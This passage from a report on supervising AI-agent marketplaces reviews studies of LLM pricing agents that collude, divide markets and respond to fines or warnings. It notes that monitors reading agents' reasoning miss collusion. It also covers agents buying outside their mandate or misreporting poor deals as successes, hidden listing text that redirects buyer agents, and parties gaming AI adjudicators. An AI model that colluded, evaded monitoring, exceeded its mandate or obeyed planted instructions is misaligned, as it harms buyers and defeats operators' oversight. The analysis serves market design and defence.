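| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the prohibition was in place.

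The threat of sanctions alone did not deter most firms. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 governed runs, and the first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round. So firms usually started to divide the market and then backed away.

The deterrence condition helps explain why such large fines were necessary. In a competitive market with these costs, each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If the firms divided the market completely and each charged the monopoly price, each would earn $1,800, a gain of $356. A fine of 35% of profit would be $630, which deters a firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 57%. A 100% fine would be $1,800, so a 20% chance is enough. If the chance were 10%, even a 100% fine wouldn't deter this collusion. The software had data on every unit that each firm made, so it was likely to detect a divided market.

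### What the experiment measured

The score measures specialisation, which doesn't always hurt buyers. The experiment copied a market designed by Lin and colleagues in 2024, whose agents often settled on making about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. The price formula from that market shows what buyers would pay:

| Outcome | Units of each product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
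| Competition | 73 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Complete division at the monopoly price | 60 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| Each firm makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other | 85 | $57.50 | $1,438 |

The last outcome would count as severe collusion on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scale, yet buyers pay less than under competition and the firms earn slightly less. Each product is made mostly by the firm that can make it cheaply, and the firms make more of it than a monopoly would. The fall from 50% to 5.6% therefore shows that sanctions changed how the firms behaved, but it doesn't show that buyers got lower prices. Lower profits don't show this either, since the fines themselves reduced profits.

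The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of fines from that of notices. In every round, governed firms received a notice with their status, their rival's status, any penalties and advice on how to recover. The advice was to "diversify across commodities", which improves the score, so a model could have followed it even if the fines had no influence. The written prohibition also banned specialising, but firms got no feedback under it on whether they were doing so. The study reports no test of notices without fines, or of fines without notices.

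### Separating warnings from fines

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested the two separately in a different market. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Garra measured collusion on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

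Without a regulator, the index averaged 0.57. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24. In another version, the agents received no warning, but a hidden penalty reduced their profits when prices stayed high, and the index fell to 0.08. A search of the agents' notes found no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty. They seem to have learned only that high prices were less profitable. So a fine can work without a notice. With seven runs per version, however, the difference between 0.24 and 0.08 is uncertain.

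*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* tested fines in almost the same market and got a much less encouraging result. It measured profit instead of price, with 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits:

| Experiment | No intervention | Warning or prohibition | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.57 | 0.24 (warned of monitoring) | 0.08 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, small DeepSeek-R1 model | 0.44 | 0.28 (warned of monitoring) | 0.39 |
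| The same study, GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.00 (told not to collude) | Not reported |

In the second experiment, another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and fined the firms about 4% of their profits, a similar share to Garra's penalty. How the fines were set probably mattered more than their size. Garra's penalty grew as prices rose and as overcharging continued, so firms could reduce it by cutting prices. The warden was told to keep prices low but also to fine the firms as little as possible. If a fine takes 4% of profits whatever the price, the most profitable price stays the same. This explanation is only plausible, because the two experiments also used different models.

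GPT-5.4 priced almost exactly at the competitive level when told to avoid collusion, which weakens the claim that written prohibitions don't work. The small DeepSeek model, given the same instruction, raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less. Newer models may therefore obey a prohibition that the models of 2025 ignored. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that firms may have no incentive to give their agents this instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to check whether they have.

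### Markets with more sellers

Most of these experiments had two sellers, and collusion is usually harder with more. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, the small DeepSeek model's profit index was 0.44 with two sellers and 0.15 with three. But when the agents were explicitly told to collude, three sellers colluded about as well as two. Collusion is still probably a bigger problem for specialised services with two or three sellers than for common goods with many.

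Adding sellers may be an alternative to punishment. When Garra added a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level, the other two sellers' prices fell below the new competitive level. An operator could lower entry fees or invite new sellers when a market has only two. It should count principals rather than agents, since five agents that belong to one company provide no competition.

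Requiring sellers to use different models would probably help less. In the governance-graph experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that mixing large and small models could even strengthen collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

### High prices without a cartel

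Even an accurate measure of prices doesn't show why they are high. In economics, a cartel holds together because its members punish anyone who undercuts them. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test for this punishment by copying a simulated market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. If both sellers charge $1.81, for example, Tran and Yu make one charge $1.63 for a round and see whether its rival reacts differently than in the original market.

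Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival. One copied the model's last price, and the other kept undercutting it. When they paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned profits about 50% above the competitive level. The sellers trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% price cut, so either of them could have made more money by cutting its price. The sellers trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which made it unprofitable. But training against the undercutting rival produced pairs that enforced high prices in only four of nine attempts, and the enforcement was weak in those four.

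The two pairs need different remedies. An operator could tell the first pair's principals that they would earn more by charging less, and they might then lower their prices out of self-interest. In the second pair, a seller that cuts its price loses money because its rival retaliates, so the operator needs to punish the retaliation or bring in new sellers. A fine based only on prices would treat both pairs the same and would also penalize a seller whose costs had risen. An operator usually can't know every cost and calculate the competitive price, as the researchers could in the simulations.

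Of the nine models that set prices in these tests without special training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. An operator could run the same test by asking principals to submit their agents to a private copy of the market, although an agent might behave differently if it recognised the test.

Reading an agent's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The model's profits ranged from almost competitive to 78% of the way to monopoly level, but a second model that read its reasoning always estimated the chance of collusion at 32% to 34%. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine models and found that GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level even though its stated reasoning matched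 its behaviour unusually well. Honest reasoning about how to maximise profit can lead to high prices without any mention of collusion.

Leaving punishment to the traders is risky too. When people play games in which everyone benefits from a shared fund, they contribute more if they can pay to punish those who don't. But agents may not react to one another as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that in a game of this kind, people's contributions fell from round to round, while those of agents built on the older Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose. Punishment by other traders is also what keeps prices high in a cartel.

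### Who should bear the penalty

A sanction can fall on the model, on the agent's account or on the principal.

Sanctioning a model makes sense when the model is the cause of the violation. Okamoto and colleagues tested twelve models under identical conditions, and the share of choices that followed the regulation ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Suspending a model also stops every copy at once, which a penalty on a single account cannot do. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* goes further and argues that reasoning models should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions.

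But a model has no money to lose, and banning it would hurt every honest principal who uses it. The same model can also behave very differently under different instructions. When Garra's instructions encouraged the agents to experiment and reminded them that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 without any regulator, compared with 0.57 under the other instructions. An operator should therefore treat suspending a model as a safety measure, like a product recall, and use it when the same fault appears under many principals.

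Sanctions on the agent's account are the fastest, because software can apply them within the same round and the agent can change course straight away. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper to the governance-graph experiment, argue that agents should face incentives that make obeying the rules their best choice, because training alone can't guarantee good behaviour. The experiments on fines all tested sanctions of this kind. But an account may hold little money and cost almost nothing to replace, which weakens these sanctions.

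The principal has the most to lose, keeps the profits, and chooses the model and its instructions. Competition law also punishes the companies in a cartel. In 2025, the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for dividing up markets, sharing sensitive information and agreeing not to hire each other's staff. Some countries also punish the individuals involved.

The objection is that a principal may have done nothing worse than ask for a good profit, an instruction that was enough to produce high prices in several of these experiments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues that firms should have to show that their agents don't undermine competition, since an intention to collude won't show up in the instructions or the agent's reasoning. Celine, who is selling one bike and has no way to test a language model, would struggle to show this.

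An operator could avoid most of this unfairness by separating repayment from punishment. The principal would repay whatever its agent gained by breaking a rule, even if the principal hadn't intended the violation. It would also pay a fine only if it had told the agent to break the rule or had kept the agent running unchanged after a warning. The operator could restrict the account to protect other traders while the principal decides what to change. Repayment alone doesn't deter a principal who expects to escape detection most of the time, so the fine for ignoring a warning has to be large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition. No fined agent in these experiments had a principal who could change the agent's instructions or model in response, so how well this would work is still unknown.

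## Disputes: deciding who was wronged when agents trade

Before an operator can refund a buyer or fine a seller, somebody has to decide what happened. Large marketplaces do this through online dispute resolution, in which the two sides negotiate, accept help from a mediator or receive a binding decision. Software often handles much of the process, which has been used for enormous numbers of small disputes between people. Trade between agents adds disputes about what an agent had permission to do, and many claims worth less than it costs to review them.

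### One missing bicycle

Colin Rule directed dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal until 2011. Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, lists the usual procedures as diagnosis of the problem, direct negotiation, mediation and a binding evaluation. Suppose Celine was to send her $65 bike by carrier, and Friday's deadline passes without a delivery. The claim could go like this:

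1. **Claim.** On Saturday, Rowan's agent reports that the bike hasn't arrived. Software checks the deadline and collects the sale form, the payment record and any carrier scans.
2. **Negotiation.** Celine's agent replies that she posted the bike on Thursday, and offers $5 off if Rowan waits until Tuesday. Rowan's agent asks for $15.
3. **Mediation.** A neutral person or program suggests $10 off, with a full refund if the bike hasn't come by Tuesday night. Celine's agent refuses.
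4. **Decision.** An adjudicator reads the form, which made Celine responsible for delivery by Friday. She has a postage receipt but no proof of delivery, so Rowan wins.
5. **Enforcement.** The operator returns the $65 from escrow. If the bike turns up later, Rowan has to send it back.

Two agents can get through the second and third steps in seconds, so the only slow part is waiting for the carrier. But a settlement depends on how well each agent bargains. Rowan is entitled to $65, but a weak agent might accept $40 and report a success, much as people in Project Deal rated poor deals as fair. An operator can reduce this risk by telling both agents how an adjudicator would normally rule on the facts so far before they start bargaining. Diagnosis, as Rule describes it, similarly gives buyers and sellers key information and sets reasonable expectations.

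### eBay's 60 million disputes

Writers on online dispute resolution often say that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year. The figure goes back at least to a talk in Washington on 1 November 2010 by Rule, who built the system. He said that it handled more than 60 million disputes a year and that software alone resolved 90% of them. He repeated the 60 million in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013), when he headed a company that provides dispute resolution. The figure therefore describes eBay and PayPal as they were sixteen years ago.

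Rule's slides don't define "resolved", so the 90% could include sellers who paid as soon as they saw the claim and buyers who gave up. The remaining 10% would still be 6 million cases a year, or more than 16,000 a day. In 1999, Ethan Katsh ran eBay's first trial, which received about 200 disputes in two weeks. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, he guesses that those 200 took more human effort than the 60 million do today, which can't be right if people handled anywhere near 6 million of them.

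Rule also writes that the caseload was many times larger than the American court system's. He compares it with 294,336 civil cases in the federal district courts, which leaves out the state courts, where most American lawsuits take place.

Rule's evidence about what buyers did afterwards is more useful. His team took several hundred thousand eBay accounts and divided each buyer's spending in the three months after a given month by their spending in the three months before it. The ratio was about 108% for buyers who had filed no dispute that month and 114% for those who had. Buyers who settled with the seller reached 117%, slightly more than those who won outright, and buyers who lost also exceeded 108%. The exception was buyers whose cases took more than six weeks, who made up less than 1% of the accounts.

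Rule concludes that buyers spend more once they have seen that a marketplace can fix problems. Some of the difference may have another cause, since disputes did not occur at random, and a person who is starting to buy more has more chances to run into a bad seller. But the result for slow cases fits complaints the team had already heard from buyers, who said they would rather lose quickly than wait. An operator could apply this to agents fairly easily by setting a deadline for every step and stating what happens when someone misses it.

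### A platform that sellers could ignore

The European Union ran its own dispute platform from 2016, and it did very badly. A consumer could complain about any online purchase, and if the trader agreed, the platform passed the case to an approved dispute body. According to RPC's *EU Online Dispute Regulation Platform discontinued!* (2025), a law firm's note, only about 200 cases a year reached such a body, or 2% of complaints, which implies about 10,000 complaints a year across the EU. Bird & Bird's *The End of the European Online Dispute Resolution Platform* gives the same figures and attributes the poor results to low use by consumers and even lower acceptance by traders.

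The official reason for closing the platform, according to the European Parliament's summary, was that its performance didn't justify the public and private costs. It took its last complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. The European Union (2024) also ordered all case data deleted by that day, so nobody can now use it to study why traders didn't answer.

### Does the operator have to hold the money?

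A popular explanation for the difference is that eBay and PayPal controlled the payment and the EU platform did not. PayPal could freeze a seller's balance until the seller replied, but a trader could ignore the EU platform and keep the money.

This is probably most of the explanation, but the two systems differed in other ways too. eBay could also suspend a seller, and its buyers complained on the site where they had bought the goods. The EU platform was a separate website with no power over anyone's account. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

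Some other cases suggest that control of the money is sufficient but not necessary. ChannelX's *eBay's new dispute resolutions process in action* (2009) describes how Tom bought a camera that arrived without several of its parts. The seller wouldn't help, but when Tom rang eBay, its representative said that eBay itself would pay for replacements. Tom got his remedy without eBay taking anything from the seller or deciding who was right. Rule also lists domain name disputes at the World Intellectual Property Organization among the world's working systems. There, the winner gets the name because registrars transfer it, and no payment is involved.

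A better explanation is that a dispute system works when it can carry out its decisions without the loser's help. Escrow is the simplest way to arrange that for agents, since an agent's principal may be a shell company on another continent.

Escrow doesn't make the decision correct, though, and someone still has to judge the hard cases. Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, has sent disputes to panels of volunteer buyers and sellers, who vote on the outcome. Kleros, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, pays its jurors. Jurors deposit tokens for a chance to be selected, and those who vote with the majority receive tokens from those who don't. Both systems can be used with escrow, so they are consistent with the explanation but don't test it.

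Agents are easy to copy, which causes problems for both volunteer juries and Kleros. A principal could fill a volunteer jury with a thousand of its own agents, unless the operator admits only one juror per principal. Kleros avoids this because the chance of selection depends on the number of tokens deposited, so splitting them among a thousand accounts gains nothing. But its jurors earn money by predicting the majority, and if most of them ask the same language model, the safest vote is that model's answer.

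### What a signed mandate proves

Many disputes between agents will be about whether the buyer's own agent had permission to buy, a question that never came up on Taobao. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives an example. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

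Google's AP2 protocol is designed to supply that connection through mandates, signed records of what a principal authorised. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the basket, which the seller has also signed.

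If the user is present, they approve the final basket. If not, they sign an open mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent later signs the final version with its own key. The seller must check the basket against every condition before accepting it. In a dispute, an adjudicator recalculates the fingerprints, checks the signatures and confirms that the receipts match the mandates. All of this has to run in ordinary code, so that no language model can get around the checks with persuasive text.

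The consumer in the introduction set a £200 limit, and their agent spent £202. If the limit was in the signed mandate, a program can detect the violation immediately. The seller should have rejected the order, so it seems fair for the seller to refund it. If the consumer only mentioned the limit to the agent in chat, the seller could not have known about it. In that case, the consumer should pay and complain to whoever supplied the agent.

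Disputes over misunderstandings are harder to settle. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user must approve this. An unsure seller can also require the user to return and confirm. Suppose the agent then buys two seats in row 30 for $900. The signed mandate proves that the user approved the wording and that the price was within the limit, but not whether row 30 counts as close. If the user had approved "rows 1 to 10", the purchase would clearly have broken that condition. An operator can therefore prevent some disputes by asking agents to turn vague wishes into testable conditions before anyone signs.

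AP2's mandates record what each side agreed to but not whether the tickets were real or the bike's brakes worked. The specification also doesn't cover how to resolve a dispute, how long to keep the records or how an adjudicator obtains them. Only the buyer's agent and the seller are likely to have the checkout mandate, and one of them may want to get rid of it. The operator of a supervised marketplace can fix this by keeping a copy.

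Liability is also unsettled. PayPal explains that AP2 holds the user, the merchant or the card issuer accountable, not the agent. That makes sense because an agent has no money of its own, but it doesn't settle which of the three pays. It also omits the company that supplied a faulty agent. The simplest rule for a marketplace is that a principal is liable to the seller for any order within the mandate, and can then claim against the company that supplied its agent.

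There is little practical experience so far. Lumar (2026), which checks how ready websites are for agents, found no verified use of AP2 in live trade by outside companies as of late July. Most agents that shop at ordinary stores fill in web forms, so their purchases leave no mandate.

### When the other side misled the agent

A valid mandate can also result from a trick. Suppose Rowan's agent has permission to spend up to $100 on a bicycle, and a seller's listing contains hidden text telling language models to choose it. The agent pays $95 for a bike worth $50. The purchase is within the limit, the signatures are genuine and the bike matches its description.

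If the operator has kept the listing, planted instructions are easy to recognise, and the operator can ban them so that a refund doesn't depend on proving they worked. Ordinary persuasion is harder to judge. A false claim that another buyer is about to take the bike is a lie, and the operator can check it against its own record of offers. But a long, flattering description may be entirely true and still sway a weak model.

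Principals will claim manipulation when they merely regret a purchase, and they control their own agents' logs, so those logs are weak evidence. An operator could test the claim by giving the same model the same instructions and offers 50 times with the disputed passage and 50 times without it. If the model buys the item 45 times with the passage and 5 times without, the passage clearly affected the decision. The test works only if the operator knows which model the agent was running and can still use it. Ordinary advertising also affects decisions, so the operator would still need a rule about which effects are unfair.

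### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, has worked on a different gap in the record. In April 2026, it set out four questions for these disputes in *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the sides agreed, and what authority the agent had. Credentials can answer the first two, and a mandate can answer much of the fourth. The Legal Context Protocol, which the AAA launched with the company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026, is meant to answer the third, about the terms of the deal.

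The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to prove which terms applied to a sale. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms, calculates their fingerprint and compares it with the one the seller quoted. If they match, the agent pays, the fingerprint goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the two sides later disagree about the terms, either can recalculate the fingerprint from its own copy and check it against the payment record, so a seller that rewrites its returns policy after the sale can't pass off the new version as the old one.

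The AAA acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", and that it neither blocks a deal nor judges whether the terms are fair. The AAA argues that existing American law already allows for contracts that software concludes without a person reviewing them, so what is missing is proof. That is plausible for a dispute about wording, but proof doesn't help when both sides agree on the wording and disagree about whether a report was any good. The protocol also doesn't preserve the terms themselves, because nobody can reconstruct the document from its fingerprint if both copies are gone.

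How much it proves also depends on how fully a seller adopts it. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the draft that preceded the launch, requires only a small file on the seller's website with a link to the seller's terms. The fingerprint, a signed acceptance and a choice of dispute procedure are all optional. A seller could follow the standard and still change its terms overnight. It could also name a dispute procedure that costs far more than the goods, and a hurried agent might accept it. A marketplace operator can avoid both problems by making the fingerprint compulsory and setting one dispute procedure for everyone.

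As of early December, the American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* lists 19 contributing organisations, including Google, IBM and the payments company Circle, and says that the specification and sample software are available. It names no company that has used the protocol in real trade and no dispute whose outcome depended on it. The AAA has an interest in selling arbitration to people who adopt such terms, although it holds no seat on the committee that governs the standard.

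### Can AI decide the cases?

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol from the company SwarmSync.AI, separates disputes that code can settle from those that need judgement. A program can establish that a signature is false, that a permission had expired or that an agent went outside its mandate. It can't determine whether the work was good enough, what an ambiguous request meant or whether a product suits the buyer's purpose. Stone writes that about 40% of cases in decentralised arbitration depend on ambiguous specifications, but cites no study for this figure.

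Stone would send the second group to a panel of AI arbitrators if the purchase was worth $1,000 or less, and to people if it was worth more. The AAA already has a more cautious version. According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), its AI Arbitrator reads the documents, picks out the issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final decision. The system began with construction disputes and now accepts some other commercial cases. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that it hadn't issued any awards by March 2026, so there was no record to judge it by.

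The best measurement of accuracy in a market like this one comes from BazaarBench, where human reviewers agreed with 94% of GPT-5's sampled judgments. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. Real disputes are probably harder to judge, because nobody in BazaarBench was arguing back.

An adjudicator that is right 94% of the time might still make all its mistakes against sellers who write poor English. An operator can check for this with cases whose answers it knows. It should run each case several times, then swap the order of the two accounts, change the names and rewrite one side's statement in a plainer style. The ruling should stay the same, but it must also be correct, since an adjudicator that always ruled for the buyer would pass a test of consistency alone. The order is particularly worth testing because the buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace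 strongly favoured the first offer they received.

Parties will also try to sway the adjudicator. The operator can ban planted instructions here too, but a party that knows which model will decide its case can run the same model privately, try a thousand versions of its statement and submit the one that wins most often. An operator can make this harder by choosing the model at random after both sides submit their evidence, and by using ordinary software to establish facts such as dates and payments. Stone's draft uses a verifiable random draw to pick the arbitrators, so neither side can choose them.

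A panel of adjudicators is more accurate than one adjudicator only if its members make different mistakes. If three adjudicators are each right 94% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 94% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't raise that figure.

Appeals have the same weakness. Suppose a party that loses a $65 dispute can appeal for a $10 fee, which the operator refunds if the appeal succeeds. If the second adjudicator is independent and right 94% of the time, a party that deserved to win gains about $60 on average by appealing, while one that deserved to lose loses about $5.50. The fee therefore discourages most hopeless appeals. But if the second adjudicator tends to make the same mistakes as the first, a wronged party might have only a 10% chance of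 winning. Appealing would then cost it $2.50 on average, so it wouldn't appeal either, and the low number of appeals would wrongly suggest that the decisions were good.

Stone's draft gives a party to a smaller dispute 12 hours to appeal to a panel of five. Agents could easily meet that deadline, but the draft only lets them flag a problem, and the principal or a delegate must file the dispute. A person who is asleep could miss the deadline to appeal. For larger sums, the right to a human decision matters more, and courts may insist on it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI.

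### When the case costs more than the purchase

For small payments, all of this looks too expensive. Suppose agents make 150 million payments of ten cents each, roughly the number and typical size of the x402 payments on Base, and buyers dispute 0.1% of them. That is 150,000 disputes over a total of $15,000. A reviewer who earns $24 an hour costs ten cents every 15 seconds, so spending any longer than that on a claim would cost more than refunding it.

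| Way of handling each case | Cost per case | Cost of 150,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for five minutes | $2.00 | $300,000 |
| Internet Court, a panel of 1,001 AI validators | $0.85 to $1.45 | $127,500 to $217,500 |
| A refund with no questions | $0.10 | $15,000 |
| One reading by a language model | about $0.02 | about $3,000 |

The price for Internet Court, a dispute service for crypto payments, comes from Forkast. The last row uses the cost of judging one decision in BazaarBench. Having a model read a dispute once is affordable, but often its only evidence would be the two agents' conflicting accounts.

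The Stone protocol's lowest tier has no dispute window, so a payment there is final. *Level 4*, part of the draft Legal Context Protocol, describes disputes after the event as uneconomic for high-volume, low-value trade and suggests checking the delivery before the payment goes through. That check works for a known file but doesn't catch most of the problems buyers complain about.

The alternative, refunding every claim automatically, would cost more than the $15,000 in dispute, which is only 0.1% of the total trade. Claims will rise once agents learn that every claim succeeds, because a principal can have its agents claim on every payment. If disputes rise to 5% of payments, refunds will cost $750,000. If sellers fund the refunds, buyers can take their services for nothing. If the operator funds them, a cheat can run both the buyer and the seller. Its seller keeps the ten cents, its buyer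 gets ten cents back, and repeating this a million times makes $100,000, less fees.

Limiting refunds per principal helps. The operator could refund buyers from the seller's money, without question, until a buyer's claims reach 1% of its spending. That is ten times the normal rate, so honest buyers would seldom reach it, and a cheat would gain at most a 1% discount. Paying more claims has a limited benefit in any case. Rule found that eBay could raise satisfaction this way, but that the gain soon disappeared if the payments stopped.

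With sampling, the operator refunds every claim immediately and later investigates a random 1%, which still deters some false claims. At five minutes each, these 1,500 investigations cost $3,000. If investigations were always right, a fine of about $10 would make a false ten-cent claim unprofitable. But they are sometimes wrong, and a buyer fined $10 for an honest ten-cent claim will want to appeal, which brings back the cost that sampling was meant to avoid. Sampling also encourages buyers to make claims that nobody can disprove, such as that a weather reading arrived but was wrong at the time.

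With pooled insurance, every buyer pays a premium of 0.1% into a fund that covers refunds. This spreads the losses but, like other third-party insurance, does little to make sellers deliver properly. The operator can counter this by charging the premium to sellers and raising it for those with many claims. A single large failure could also exhaust the fund. If a faulty update causes 5 million deliveries to fail in one night, the claims come to $500,000, more than 33 times what the fund collected.

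Of these, refunds with a limit per principal and a sample of investigations look the most workable, because each partly makes up for the other's weakness. The operator can also combine small claims. A thousand ten-cent claims by one buyer against one seller can be handled as a single $100 dispute, and the draft protocol similarly mentions settling accounts in batches. When the claims come from different buyers, the operator can group them by seller and bring the case itself. If 20,000 buyers report that the same data service sent empty files, a person could spend four hours on the seller's records for $96 and settle $2,000 of claims. A rival could try to fake such a case, so the operator should count the principals behind the 20,000 complaints before investigating.

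## The operator's own conduct, and trade outside its reach

An operator that combines thousands of small complaints and brings the case itself acts as prosecutor. It also wrote the rule, recorded the evidence and holds the money, and it may choose the judge. Traders accept this because it protects them from one another, but nothing so far protects them from the operator. The operator also has no power outside its marketplace, where agents can easily trade.

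### Fees from dishonest sellers

Most marketplaces take a percentage of each sale. At 5%, the operator earns $3.25 from Celine's $65 bicycle whether or not the brakes work. Suppose a seller's agent sells $10,000 of goods a day, and $200 of them are fakes. The operator earns $500 a day from this seller. If buyers bear the losses, expelling the seller costs the operator $500 a day. Even if the operator refunds the buyers itself, it makes $300 a day by letting the seller stay.

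A refund promise gives the operator a direct reason to expel a seller only when the operator refunds a larger share of that seller's sales than it takes as its fee. It has another reason if the seller's buyers leave the marketplace, but people who don't notice their losses, like those with weaker agents in Project Deal, have no reason to leave.

An operator that keeps the fines and bonds it collects can make money by convicting honest sellers. It should pay the money to the victims or into a fund that somebody else controls.

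### Operators that kept the escrow

The clearest cases of operators stealing from their own traders come from darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell illegal drugs. These markets use escrow, ratings and dispute moderators because their customers can't go to court. In March 2015, the administrators of the Evolution market disappeared with bitcoin worth an estimated $12 million. In 2019, the operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million, according to investigators, before German police arrested three men.

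In March 2024, after users of Incognito Market lost access to their money, its operator threatened to publish their messages and order records unless they paid between $100 and $20,000 each. An operator can therefore abuse the records it keeps for monitoring.

The temptation to run off depends on how long the operator holds the money:

days of fees that the escrow is worth = days each payment is held ÷ fee rate

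With a 5% fee and a two-week hold, the escrow contains as much money as the operator earns in fees over 280 days, however large the market is. If sellers also post a $50 bond on every $65 sale, the figure rises to about 495 days. The bonds protect buyers from sellers, but they also give the operator more to steal. If the buyer's agent can check a file within a minute, the hold can be that short, and the escrow is worth only 20 minutes of fees.

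A registered company with a known owner has more to lose than an anonymous drug dealer, but that doesn't always keep it honest. FTX was a well-known crypto exchange with a famous founder, and about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing when it collapsed in November 2022.

It is safer if the operator can't take the money on its own. An outside bank can hold it, or the payment can require two of three digital keys, with one each for the buyer, the seller and the operator. If the sale goes well, the buyer and seller release the money together. In a dispute, the operator adds its key to the winner's. The operator could still steal by posing as a seller and ruling in its own favour. Some darknet markets offered payments with shared keys, and people found them awkward, but software agents would have no trouble with the keys.

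### Selling against its own traders

An operator that also sells has a reason to favour its own goods. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In 2021, Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion, later reduced, for reserving benefits such as the Prime label for sellers who used Amazon's delivery service.

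The Commission also investigated whether Amazon used private data about independent sellers to help its own retail business. That case ended in 2022 without a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use the data in this way and to treat all sellers equally when choosing which offer to feature.

Private data matters even more when agents trade. To block orders above a buyer's limit, the operator needs to know the limit. If the operator's own selling agent could see that Rowan will pay up to $100, it could ask $99 for a bike that other sellers would sell for $65. The sale records would not look suspicious, because the price is within the mandate and Rowan's agent agreed to it. The program that checks limits should therefore be separate from the operator's sales business and return only whether an order is allowed.

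The framework by Reid and colleagues doesn't deal with this conflict. It leaves market failures out of its scope and treats a platform's own agents as ordinary participants, which works only if those agents have no special access.

### Liability for sellers' goods

Making an operator pay for the harm its sellers cause should give it a reason to supervise them. American courts have disagreed about when it must pay.

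In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a woman bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller using a made-up trading name. The battery exploded and burned her, and the seller never appeared in court. A California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be liable even if it hadn't been careless, because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the parcel. A year later, in *Amazon v. McMillan*, a toddler had swallowed the battery from a remote control, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled the other way. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote too, but had never owned it, so it wasn't the seller under Texas law.

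In July 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of more than 400,000 hazardous items it had stored and shipped for other companies, and so was responsible for recalling them. Amazon challenged the decision in court in 2025.

Basing liability on control can discourage operators from supervising trade. If storing goods and handling payments makes an operator liable, it can reduce its risk by doing neither and only posting listings. A better rule would make an operator liable when it fails to take reasonable precautions, whether or not it chose to supervise.

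These cases also concern dangerous products. A worthless research report injures nobody, so the buyer would usually have to rely on the contract instead. The law is unsettled even for companies that use agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) leave open whether a company should be strictly liable for its agents, meaning liable without proof of fault. They warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless the companies also had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. An operator that was liable for thousands of other people's agents would also need this.

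### Amazon and other companies' agents

An operator can use its control over admission to keep out competitors as well as cheats. The main test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant broke the site's terms, sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, and made requests that resembled ordinary browsing.

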